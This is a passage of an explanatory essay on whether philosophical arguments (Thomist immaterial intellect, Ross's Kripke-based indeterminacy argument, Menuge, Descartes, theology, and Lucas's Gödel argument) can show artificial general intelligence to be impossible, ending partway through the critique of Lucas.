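# Can metaphysical arguments rule out artificial general intelligence?

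## What it means to say that artificial general intelligence is impossible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical software that could do virtually any cognitive task, such as reasoning, writing, research or planning, as well as a human can. "Narrow" systems, by contrast, do one job, such as playing chess. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and most of the public argument is about when it will arrive. A smaller group of philosophers, theologians and mathematicians holds that such software cannot exist.

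Saying that AGI can never come is different from forecasting that it will not come by 2040. Someone who makes that forecast may think that the remaining problems are hard or that money will run short, and could change their mind if a new system did something surprising. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also made a forecast when he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade (Fortune, 2026). By contrast, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call AGI impossible, and "not merely distant or difficult".

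An argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible would make forecasting its arrival pointless only if the argument were about as secure as a mathematical proof and ruled out the same thing that forecasters are predicting. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about the number π which implies that nobody can construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle. After that it made no sense to ask when somebody would manage it, or to plot how close the latest attempts had come. A comparable proof about AGI would remove the probability that forecasters assign to every date, and would make trends in computing power and test scores irrelevant to the question. But people use "AGI" in two senses, so what an argument rules out is often not what forecasters are predicting.

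### Two definitions

In a 2021 forecasting report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a typical capability definition, which is based on what a system can do. He defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can match any person at "virtually any cognitive task" without costing more than a person would. A collection of narrower programs working together would count as much as a single artificial agent. The cost condition matters because a machine that matched people at a million dollars an hour would fail the definition, but that failure would not be a discovery about the nature of mind.

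A mental definition also requires the system to have real understanding, consciousness or a will. It is close to what the philosopher John Searle called "strong AI". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) describe this as the "internalist" view, on which a system could meet every performance benchmark for AGI and still only simulate intelligence because it lacks subjective experience. They leave the view out of their survey of definitions because they say it gives engineers no falsifiable test.

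Imagine a program that runs a small law practice for twenty years. It drafts contracts, negotiates with the other side, learns Portuguese when a client needs it and comforts a widow. Critics look for a cognitive task that some person does better or more cheaply, and they don't find one. Suppose also that the program has no conscious experience and that the words it produces mean nothing to it. It is AGI by Davidson's definition but not by the mental definition, so a philosopher using the mental definition could truthfully say that AGI had never arrived, even though the program had put the town's other lawyers out of work.

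### Whether "general" means anything

The word "any" makes even the capability definition troublesome. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu took the word literally in an essay arguing that AGI is impossible, published in the online magazine The Hinternet (2025). He wrote that in March 2025 ChatGPT was bad at Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers in a province of Uzbekistan, and he thought AI would probably handle it by 2027. But there are also village dialects that have no name, and private words used only within a single household. He imagines five-year-old twins who call cows "bows" to see their mother's reaction. The list of human tasks is endless, so anyone who announces AGI is making an arbitrary "call".

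After readers objected, Smith-Ruiu conceded in a follow-up in The Hinternet that AGI's defenders always mean a system that could in principle learn to perform any human task, rather than one that already performs them all. Such a system could learn a new task as a linguist meeting Karakalpak for the first time could work out its grammar. He also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual" from his definition halfway through the first essay. The concession removes most of his argument about capability. A stranger riding in the twins' car doesn't know what a "bow" is either until he works it out, and no sensible standard of human performance would require him to know already. Smith-Ruiu's remaining complaint is about how engineers picture people. He thinks human beings act mostly from desire and affection, and that a catalogue of tasks misses this. That may well be true, but it doesn't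 limit what software can learn.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a more radical objection, that even humans lack general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people are specialised animals under an illusion of generality, with their weakness at chess as evidence. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the human brain approximately fits that description. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that all learning and optimisation methods perform equally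 well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on others.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar 2026) gives the most formal version. It writes the property as $\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$, which an agent $A$ has only relative to a family of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, a distribution $\mu$ that gives each task its weight, a performance measure $\Pi$ and a budget of resources $B$. In Majumdar's central proof, an agent scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark is set between the two scores. The agent qualifies if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. So in his view "this system is AGI", with no distribution stated, is undefined rather than false. Majumdar adds that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy the property, but his proof doesn't quite support this,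 because the weight shifted onto failing tasks has to exceed the failure rate that the definition already tolerates.

These are fair criticisms of loose talk about AGI, but they are a poor basis for claiming that AGI is impossible. If "AGI exists" has no meaning until someone specifies a range of tasks, neither does "AGI is impossible". Specifying a range isn't difficult. Davidson's definition limits it to cognitive tasks that humans perform, sets the budget at a human's wage and, with "virtually", allows some failures. It leaves open how to weight and score the tasks, so people will disagree about borderline systems, much as they might about which men are bald. The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a machine that excels at every conceivable problem, but Davidson's definition doesn't require one. Goldfeder and colleagues don't infer that machines must fall short of people. They want the field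 to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which on most readings is a more ambitious target than AGI.

### Four kinds of "cannot"

"Impossible" also needs a careful definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with ten true sentences about what people or things cannot do, each true for a different reason. Four of them illustrate the distinctions that matter for AGI.

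Something is logically impossible in a broad sense if its description contradicts itself, given what the words mean. A married bachelor is an example. (Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the strict definition, on which a proposition is logically possible if and only if it is consistent with the laws of logic.) To show that AGI is impossible in the broad sense, one would have to derive a contradiction from assuming that it exists.

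Philosophers call something metaphysically impossible when the nature of the thing rules it out, even if the idea contains no contradiction. For example, you could not have had different parents, because a child of other parents would have been somebody else. The standard examples come from chemistry. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, gives "Water is H2O" as a metaphysical necessity, and nobody could have learned that by reasoning alone. The view that thought by its nature belongs to something immaterial, so that no arrangement of matter could think, is a claim of metaphysical impossibility.

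Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature forbid it, as they forbid travel faster than light. Some philosophers think that the laws could not have been otherwise, which would make physical impossibility a kind of metaphysical impossibility, but engineers face the same barrier on either view.

Travelling from London to New York in under an hour is impossible only in practice, because no one has yet built an aircraft that fast. New technology could make it possible. A forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive can therefore account for practical obstacles. Logical, metaphysical and physical impossibility together make up impossibility in principle, and if artificial general intelligence were impossible in any of these ways, there would be no arrival to forecast.

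It isn't always clear which kind of impossibility an author has established. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible because no one can build adequate mathematical models of the complex systems that produce human intelligence. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) argues that their earlier book making this case showed AGI to be practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not logically impossible. He points to their statement that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any "known" type of model. To rule out all models, they would need to prove that no other type could exist, and Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith still say AGI will never be possible. They don't regard the behaviour of such systems as uncomputable once someone knows the equations and starting conditions,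 but they say nobody can obtain these. Whether a permanent barrier to knowledge counts as impossibility in principle depends on what makes it permanent, which Rapaport thinks they haven't established.

### Physicalism, dualism and computability

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind is physical or fixed by the physical. A physicalist expects an atom-for-atom copy of a person, in the same surroundings, to think the same thoughts.

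Dualists hold that the mind, or some part or property of it, is not physical. René Descartes took the mind to be a separate substance that acts on the body, so a complete physical account of the brain would leave some human behaviour unexplained. This view gives some reason to expect that machines will fail at certain tasks. Many modern dualists make the weaker claim that physics may account for every movement a person makes, including speech, and leave out only what experience is like. That claim alone gives no reason to expect such failures.

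A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if a computer could work out the output by a step-by-step procedure. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone accepts, a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) could calculate anything that an idealised human could calculate by following mechanical rules. No such procedure can solve some well-defined problems. For example, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Rapaport describes the field of AI as an inquiry into how much of cognition is computable.

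Some physicalists think AGI is impossible, and some dualists think it is possible. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, call their position a version of strict materialism. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reads the physicist Roger Penrose as holding that the brain is a mechanical system that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce, which makes it physical but not computable. On that view, software will never do what a brain does, but engineers could in principle build another device that uses the same processes. Chalmers himself defends a kind of dualism, and in the same paper he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

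### The bridging premise

The arguments against AGI differ a great deal in content. As arguments about what machines can do, they share a form:

1. Humans have some property P.
2. Machines cannot have P.
3. Task T needs P.
4. So machines cannot do T.

P might be an immaterial intellect, consciousness, or insight that no algorithm can match. Philosophers spend most of their effort trying to show that humans have P and machines can't have it. They often give the bridging premise, that T requires P, only a sentence or leave it out.

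Showing that a machine lacks a human trait doesn't show that it can't do a task, unless the task requires that trait. Human chess players, for example, want to win. Even if a chess program wants nothing and never could, it can still win, because winning requires only good moves. Programs now beat every human alive, and Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write one that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the greatest player ever.

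A bridging premise can also be trivially true. If T is "playing chess for the love of it", a program without desires can't perform T, because the description of the task includes a desire. The chess itself is still the same. The mental definition of AGI similarly makes understanding or consciousness part of what AGI is. Someone who shows that machines must lack them has therefore shown that AGI in that sense is impossible, but has shown nothing about which jobs machines will do.

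One bridging premise with real content is that a machine that receives no light or other information about a printed page cannot read the page aloud, because its output depends on that information. An argument against AGI has to show that performance depends on P in a similar way, for every possible method of doing the task. The fact that people use understanding when they translate a poem doesn't show that every method of translating one requires it. In Rapaport's usage, one system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates the other only if it also goes through the same internal steps. The capability definition requires only simulation, so a defender of the bridging premise must rule out even methods that no human has ever used.

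Chalmers groups objections to AI by which part of the idea of copying a brain in a computer they attack. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that no computational machine could emulate human cognition. Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation need not have a mind. Unlike the other objections, Searle's and Block's do not bear on performance, and Chalmers sets them aside by measuring intelligence wholly through behaviour. He argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Searle's argument would bear on a forecast only if one added that a system without understanding must eventually fail at some task that people manage. A machine that succeeded at the task would refute this added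 claim about performance.

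## The argument that intellect is immaterial

Aristotle held that understanding, unlike sight, has no bodily organ. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, built this into his account of the human soul, and philosophers who follow him (Thomists) still defend it. If they are right, people have an immaterial intellect, which no machine could have. That would not settle whether a machine needs such an intellect to do the work people do.

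### Universals and particulars

By "intellect" Thomists mean something narrower than the mind. The philosopher Edward Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, treats feeling a pain and picturing a face as bodily events, of a kind that other animals have too. What he takes to be immaterial is the ability to form concepts, combine them into judgments and reason from one judgment to another. The traditional argument for this runs as follows:

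1. Someone who understands what a circle is grasps something that applies to every possible circle, whatever its size or place. (Philosophers call this a universal.)
2. Every material thing is a particular thing, with its own size, place and composition.
3. So no material thing can be the grasp of what a circle is.
4. So the intellect, which does the grasping, is not a material power.

Feser imagines that whenever people thought about circles, the neurons involved formed a ring. The ring would be only one particular circle, and a slightly imperfect one, so it could equally well depict an oval or a thousand-sided polygon. Mental pictures are particular and imprecise in the same way. Celestine Bittle, who wrote a logic textbook in this tradition, observed that most people can't picture exactly fifty trees in a row, as opposed to forty-nine, yet they understand the number five million as clearly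 as the number five.

Cognitive scientists don't usually suppose that the brain stores pictures. On one alternative view, a brain state means "triangle" because triangles typically cause it. The philosopher John Haldane objected that every triangle is also a trilateral, a figure with three sides, so the same objects would cause the brain states for both concepts, even though the concepts differ. A materialist can fairly reply to this example that angles and sides are different things, and that a brain could combine a symbol for "three" with a symbol for either one.

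Robert Pasnau, a critic of Aquinas's version, thinks it confuses what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. Bob's thought about a red sports car isn't red, and by the same reasoning a thought about something immaterial needn't be immaterial. Feser replies that a thought also shares the relevant feature of the universal it is about, because the thought of a circle applies to every circle, just as the universal does. But the printed word "circle" also applies to every circle, and it is a patch of ink. On Feser's view, the ink has meaning only because people give it one by convention. The dispute therefore depends on whether anything physical could have a definite meaning without getting it from a mind.

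### Adding and quadding

James Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, took up that question using tools from twentieth-century analytic philosophy. In a blog post defending him, Feser (2013) gave the argument in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning by *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Calling it determinate means that the thinker is following one definite rule, which settles the right answer in every possible case, including cases the thinker will never meet. As Ross puts it, someone who adds two elevens is doing what would have given forty-four if the numbers had been two twenty-twos.

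To show that physical processes lack this feature, he borrowed an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke defined an odd rule called "quus", written here as $\oplus$:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that the owner of a pocket calculator has so far used it only for numbers below 57.

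| Numbers entered | Display | Result by addition | Result by quus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 and 31 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | not yet tried | 125 | 5 |

The record so far fits both rules. If the owner enters 68 and 57 and sees 125, that rules out quus but not a similar rule that departs from addition at a higher number. Ross's example gives ordinary sums up to a limit of $10^{40}$ years, longer than he expects the universe to last, and the sum plus one beyond it. However long the record grows, some rival rule will fit it as well as addition does. Ross concludes that the machine isn't really following either rule, because following one would exclude the other.

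An engineer could rule out quus by inspecting the calculator's circuits, since a calculator built to follow quus would need an extra part to check for numbers of 57 or more. But Ross can restate the problem with a different example. An ordinary eight-digit calculator can't display the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. Its circuits fit the rule "give the sum if there is room for it, and otherwise show an error" better than they fit addition, which has no upper limit. People say that the calculator adds because they treat the error as a limitation of the machine rather than part of the rule. Kripke similarly argued that whether an odd output is a malfunction depends on which program the designer meant the machine to run, which can't be determined from the circuits alone.

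Several critics have tried to find the missing fact elsewhere. Peter Dillard argued that there is a physical difference between an "and" gate and an "or" gate, two of the small circuits that make up computers. Feser answers that the same circuit could be a faulty gate of the other kind. Brian Leftow suggested that a brain together with its surroundings might determine what a brain alone cannot. Feser thinks this only makes the machine bigger, since one can still ask whether the next output of the whole arrangement is a sum or a fault. Dillard also took Kripke's puzzle to concern only what observers can find out, but Kripke had written that even an omniscient God could not find a fact that settled it.

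So far, though, people seem to be in the same position as calculators, since Kripke's puzzle was originally about a person. Nothing in your past answers, your memories or the images in your head shows that you meant "plus" rather than "quus", and Kripke concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what anyone means. Ross argued instead that people certainly do add, so if nothing physical could make that true, people must be more than physical.

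His case therefore depends on the claim that human thought is determinate, and he thinks that denying it has unacceptable consequences. Feser argues that the denial would mean nobody has ever added two numbers, which he finds wildly implausible. It would also leave mathematics and logic without a foundation, and natural science depends on both. He adds that if people only ever approximate valid reasoning, then the materialist's own arguments aren't valid. And to deny that people add, you must already have a definite idea of what adding is, which is a determinate thought of the kind you are denying.

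These difficulties arise mainly for someone who says that thought has no definite content at all. A physicalist can make the milder claim that human adding is as determinate as people's settled habits of calculating, checking and correcting one another make it. Those habits leave no doubt that 68 plus 57 is 125. The physicalist does give up the idea that a single act of adding fixes the answer for infinitely many numbers that nobody could write down. Ross says that people's inability to handle very long numbers is accidental and doesn't affect what they are doing when they add. But a defender of the calculator could say the same about its eight-digit limit, and Ross would then need an independent reason for treating the two cases differently.

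In a related reply, taken from Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, Dillard proposes that to say someone means addition by "plus" is to say that the community accepts how that person uses the word. Feser, following John Searle, objects that this assumes "acceptance" or "agreement" has a definite meaning. He would rather treat meaning something as a basic kind of state, with no nature apart from its content. Kripke called that answer desperate and mysterious, and Feser replies that a mysterious answer is better than an incoherent one.

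Ross's last argument is the hardest for the physicalist to answer. Mathematicians do define addition for all numbers, and it is unclear what about their brains gives the definition its meaning. No answer to Kripke's puzzle has won general agreement. But the lack of an accepted physical account is a weak reason to conclude that there can't be one, especially when the alternative is to call the mental state basic and explain it no further.

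### The calculator still works

If Ross is right so far, the owner of the calculator still loses nothing, since the display shows 125 and the tax return is correct. Ross readily accepts this. He writes that a machine gets people's results "perhaps even more reliably than we do", and that it adds the way puppets walk. He also compares it to a flight simulator, which really trains pilots even though they aren't flying.

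Ross's argument assumes that the machine performs well. The calculator's rule is indeterminate because its record fits addition and some rival rule equally well, and the record can fit addition only if the answers are correct. Ross also allows the two rules to diverge at a point beyond anything that will ever happen, so the property he denies to machines need not affect their output in the lifetime of the universe. His conclusion bears on AGI by the mental definition, but it gives no reason to expect a program to fail at arithmetic, writing contracts or designing experiments, because his point about physical processes applies equally to all of them.

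Someone could add to the older argument from universals the premise that nothing without concepts can do geometry. The support would be that other animals, which on the Thomist view have sensation and imagination but no concepts, don't do geometry. But calculators, which on this view also lack concepts, already do arithmetic that no other animal can. Machines can evidently reach such results without abstract thought, even if animals can't.

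### Five powers of the soul

In *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (*Religions*, 2025), Angus Menuge applies similar reasoning to large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He says they lack five powers of the soul: insight into truth, "meta-insight", free will, access to necessary truths, and a creativity that goes beyond recombining what already exists. He thinks these powers will "likely" remain beyond every purely physical system that adapts to its environment. Since he counts brains among such systems, he infers that people must have something immaterial. The word "likely" makes his claim more cautious than Ross's.

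Menuge defines insight as understanding why something is true. An LLM can learn *modus ponens* from examples, but with bad examples it would have learned a fallacy just as readily. He therefore thinks the model is right only by accident, like a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time. He adds that months of bad arguments wouldn't shake a student who had followed the proof of the rule, while retraining would soon make the model abandon it. But a well-trained model can apply the rule correctly thousands of times in succession, which makes it more like a working clock that somebody could have set wrong. Retraining also changes the model internally, which is much more drastic than giving a student bad books.

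Knowledge of necessary truths raises the same issue. Past cases can show that a rule has always worked, but not that it must. Yet logic students can prove that *modus ponens* never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Menuge argues that a physical system couldn't reach such a truth, because propositions and logical relations exist outside space and time and can't act on it. He thinks the soul perceives them directly. But how a soul could do this is at least as puzzling as how a brain could, and computers can check proofs of this kind line by line.

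Meta-insight is the power to notice where one's own instructions are leading. As a joke, a colleague of Menuge's put two entries in the index of a book: "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". Readers notice the circle and stop turning pages, but a program caught in such a loop normally runs until something outside it intervenes. Menuge grants that programmers can add a monitor that catches many loops, and that people can't always tell when they are in one. But he replies, following J. R. Lucas, that the program with the monitor is a new machine, whereas a person who notices the loop is still the same person. His point about identity may be sound, but it doesn't limit what work a machine can do, since the new machine gets out of the loop.

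Menuge's claim about creativity comes closest to a prediction. His examples include Leonardo da Vinci, who designed a flying machine when machines and flying animals existed but flying machines did not. As evidence that AI can't create in this way, he cites a 2024 experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in which language models were trained on the output of earlier models. By the ninth generation, text about English architecture had degenerated into repeated talk of jackrabbits. Menuge proposes testing whether an AI given only what it could take in physically from the world, as people do through their senses, could invent coherent imaginary worlds. He conjectures that it would fail.

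Menuge deserves credit for offering a test, but the evidence for his conjecture is thin. In his account, Leonardo combined two things he already knew, which looks much like recombination. The jackrabbit experiment deprived the models of fresh input, and people don't invent much in that condition either. A fair test would also need a human subject who had never heard a story, because people's sensory input includes what others have said and written. If an AI did pass, Menuge would be wrong about how AI can perform, but he could still say that the machine had no insight into what it had made. Early in the article, he concedes that LLMs can produce output that people would need intelligence to produce.

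### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes thought that the lack of a rational soul would show in behaviour. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines built to look and move like people, and gave two ways of telling them from real people. First, a machine might utter words, and even cry out when touched in a certain place, but it could never arrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, a machine might do some things better than any human, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it wasn't acting from knowledge.

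Descartes expected this because he considered reason a universal instrument, which serves on every kind of occasion, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough arrangements to act as people do in all the circumstances of life. He meant that this was too unlikely to take seriously, which is a weaker claim than that the idea contradicts itself.

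His argument has the bridging premise that Ross's lacks, and it was sensible in an age of clockwork. Alan Turing undermined it in 1936 when he described a universal machine, a single device that can do the work of any other computing machine given the right program. Engineers no longer have to build new parts for each new task, and with machine learning they don't have to write a reply for every possible remark either.

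Current AI systems are strong evidence against Descartes's prediction about conversation. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, grants that AI can produce text indistinguishable from what people write. Chatbots answer questions nobody has asked before, in many languages, and usually to the point. They also make strange mistakes, and a patient examiner may still expose their limits. But Descartes expected machines to fall short of even the dullest people in ordinary talk.

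The test of action is harder to settle, because "all the circumstances of life" covers an endless range of tasks, including nursing a baby and mending a roof, and some of these also require a good robot body. Menuge quotes a 2023 study in which Microsoft researchers reported that a single model, GPT-4, could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting. Those fields are far from everything, but Descartes expected machines to remain collections of separate tricks, and one program that can work in both law and medicine counts against his reason for expecting that. If such programs keep failing at some tasks, their defenders and critics will need another explanation.

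### How a soul could change what a brain does

Physics can explain behaviour under David Chalmers's kind of dualism, so his dualism gives him no reason to expect machines to fail at tasks that people can do. A dualist who wants to argue that machines are limited in what they can do has to hold that the intellect causes events in the brain that physical causes alone would not produce.

In 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul with no physical extension could move a body, and dualists have been trying to answer her since. Critics often add that a soul moving a body would violate the conservation of energy. Dualists commonly reply that energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside it affects, so treating the brain as such a system already assumes that no soul acts on it. The reply is logically sound, but it provides no evidence that the brain is open to such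 influence.

Menuge looks for that evidence in psychology, as part of his case for free will. In an experiment that Kevin Ochsner and colleagues published in 2002, people looked at disturbing pictures and either attended to their natural reactions or tried to reinterpret the pictures neutrally. Reinterpretation reduced activity in brain regions associated with emotion. The psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz taught patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder to shift their attention when they felt an urge to repeat a pointless task, and reported detectable changes in their brains after ten weeks. Menuge takes both as signs that conscious will has a power of its own to change the brain.

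A physicalist would expect the same results. If an effort of will is itself a brain process, it can change other brain processes, much as practising the piano does. An experiment would favour the soul only if it found a nerve cell that fired without sufficient physical cause, and neither study looked for one. Menuge answers that no physical description of the brain implies that it is conscious or has purposes. That may be true, but it returns the argument to what the brain is. It would leave the brain's activity unexplained only if consciousness had effects beyond those of the neurons, which is what the two sides dispute.

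Feser uses Aristotle's terms to describe brain activity as the matter of a thought and the intellect's activity as its form. He sees the two as making up one event, not as a soul pushing neurons about. He compares a thought to a sentence. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in different sounds. The proposition isn't a sound, but people need sounds or marks to convey it. On this analogy, brain damage impairs thinking for roughly the same reason that smudged ink makes a sentence hard to read. In a later post, Feser (2017) writes that the intellect survives the body's destruction but can't do much on its own, and compares death to a "full body amputation".

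This avoids Elisabeth's question about pushing, and it fits what neurologists see in their patients. But it doesn't settle whether the neurons would have done the same without the intellect. If they would, then on this account a machine doesn't need an intellect for any task. Otherwise, Feser, like Menuge, needs a departure from ordinary physical causes.

Even if the soul really does interfere, AGI could still be possible, because a machine can copy the results of a process without containing the process. LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so if souls helped to shape that text, the models have been learning from the work of souls. Menuge calls LLMs conduits for human information, and suspects that this makes them permanently dependent on people. But AGI would be out of reach only if some human work had patterns that no such copying could capture, and the existence of a soul doesn't show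 that such work exists.

### What churches and theologians have said

*Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments on 28 January 2025, describes AGI as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and notes that many researchers hope to build one. That passage takes no position on whether they will succeed. The document then objects to the word "intelligence". On the Catholic view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and includes love, moral judgment and openness to God. Applied to AI, the word is used functionally, to mean only that a system produces suitable responses. The document therefore holds that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think".

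The Vatican's wording on AI's limits varies. It calls AI "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework", which sounds permanent. But in the next paragraph, the Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, and the comparison throughout is with "current AI systems". It also grants that AI often rivals or surpasses people in how quickly and skillfully it generates things. *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the note, points out that, unlike many earlier notes from the doctrinal department, this one was not meant to correct doctrinal errors.

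The note grants that AI can perform tasks but denies that it thinks, which comes close to Ross's position on calculators. A Catholic who accepts the note has grounds for denying that AGI by the mental definition could exist, but these passages don't name any cognitive task that software will never be able to do. The pope has since issued an encyclical, a formal letter that carries more weight than a departmental note. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which Leo signed on 15 May, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

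Theologians outside the Vatican disagree about what machines could achieve. Marius Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, leaves open whether AI can reach the human level, and adds that robots which behaved exactly like people might still have a completely different inner life, or none. He thinks the arrival of human-level AI could help theology, as Darwin's work did. For centuries most Christians took the biblical statement that God made humans in his image to refer to an ability, usually reason. After Darwin, many theologians took it to refer to humanity's relationships or its role in the world instead, and a clever machine threatens the doctrine less on those readings.

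Two theologians with training in computer science hold very different views of AI. Dorobantu reports that Noreen Herzfeld sees AI as an attempt to create a companion to replace a lost relationship with God, and expects it to fail because AI will never be capable of authentic relationships. Anne Foerst sees building AI as an expression of God-given creativity. She is willing to drop the claim that being made in God's image makes humans different in kind from animals or machines, and thinks human-level AI could cure people of their pretensions. Herzfeld's objection is about relationships, so one could accept it and still expect machines to take over most cognitive work.

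In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing considered the religious objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine, so no machine can think. He replied that this seriously restricts God's omnipotence. He granted that God can't make one equal to two, but argued that God could surely give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain. The same would hold for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. Turing offered his reply as speculation and said that theological arguments didn't impress him much.

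Turing's reply is a good one to the objection as he stated it, since where God has put souls so far doesn't limit where he could put them. It works less well against a Thomist, for whom the soul is the form of a living body and a computer is an artefact whose functions come from its makers. On that view, a thinking computer might be closer to a contradiction, like one equalling two. God could perhaps turn the machine into a living, rational creature, but it would then no longer be a mere machine. Turing's reply works slightly better against Ross, who denies that thinking can be *wholly* physical. A computer to which God had added an immaterial intellect wouldn't be wholly physical either. Engineers couldn't add the intellect themselves, and if Ross is right about calculators, they might not be able to tell from the machine's answers whether God had done so.

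## The argument from Gödel's theorems

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue that for any given computer there is a truth of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish but the computer never can. Their evidence is a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Unlike Ross's argument, which allows that a calculator could get every sum right, theirs would limit what machines can do.

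### The first incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules must be definite enough that a computer could list everything the system proves. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. A computer program that prints arithmetical statements corresponds to a formal system, so results about formal systems also apply to such programs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

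Gödel's theorem applies to any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic, roughly the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. For every such F, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G, that F cannot prove.

To construct G, Gödel gave every formula and every proof in F a code number. Claims about what F can prove then became claims about numbers, which F can express. He used the coding to build a sentence that is true exactly when F has no proof of it:

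$$G \leftrightarrow \text{there is no proof of } G \text{ in } F$$

Suppose F proved G. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, and F can carry out any such calculation, so F would also prove that G has a proof. That amounts to the denial of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, which is exactly the condition for G to be true.

Adding G to F as a new axiom gives a stronger system, which has an unprovable truth of its own. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F also can't prove Con(F), the true statement that F is consistent, though some stronger systems can. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves that PA is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order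 arithmetic, and so on without end.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by definite rules corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, there is a sentence G that F can't prove, so the machine can never produce G as true.
3. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
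4. So a human mind can do something that this machine can't.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could build G into an improved machine, but that machine would have a new unprovable sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever wouldn't help, because that instruction is itself a finite rule, and the theorem applies to any machine that follows it. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to put forward one definite machine and Lucas then looks for something it can't do.

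Alan Turing had discussed this kind of argument in his 1950 paper, calling it the mathematical objection. He granted that every particular machine has questions it can't answer, but pointed out that people often give wrong answers too. He added that another machine might answer a question that defeats the first, so there would be "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that he was trying to show that minds are different from machines, not superior to them, and that one difference is enough, however "niggling". If a mind were a machine, it would be one particular machine, so he needs only to be able to beat any particular machine that somebody proposes.

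Lucas is right about the logic of the game. But he wins a round only if he can see that G is true, and he must be able to do this for any machine his opponent chooses.

### What a human can prove

Most critics attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning doesn't give a human a proof of G. It gives a proof of the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G", and F can prove that too. The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states the exact result, which is that PA on its own proves

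$$\mathrm{Con}(F) \rightarrow G$$

Since F contains everything in PA, both the human and the machine can prove that G is true if F is consistent. To assert G outright, the human must also know that F is consistent. F can't prove this, but Lucas needs a reason to think that a human could always recognise it.

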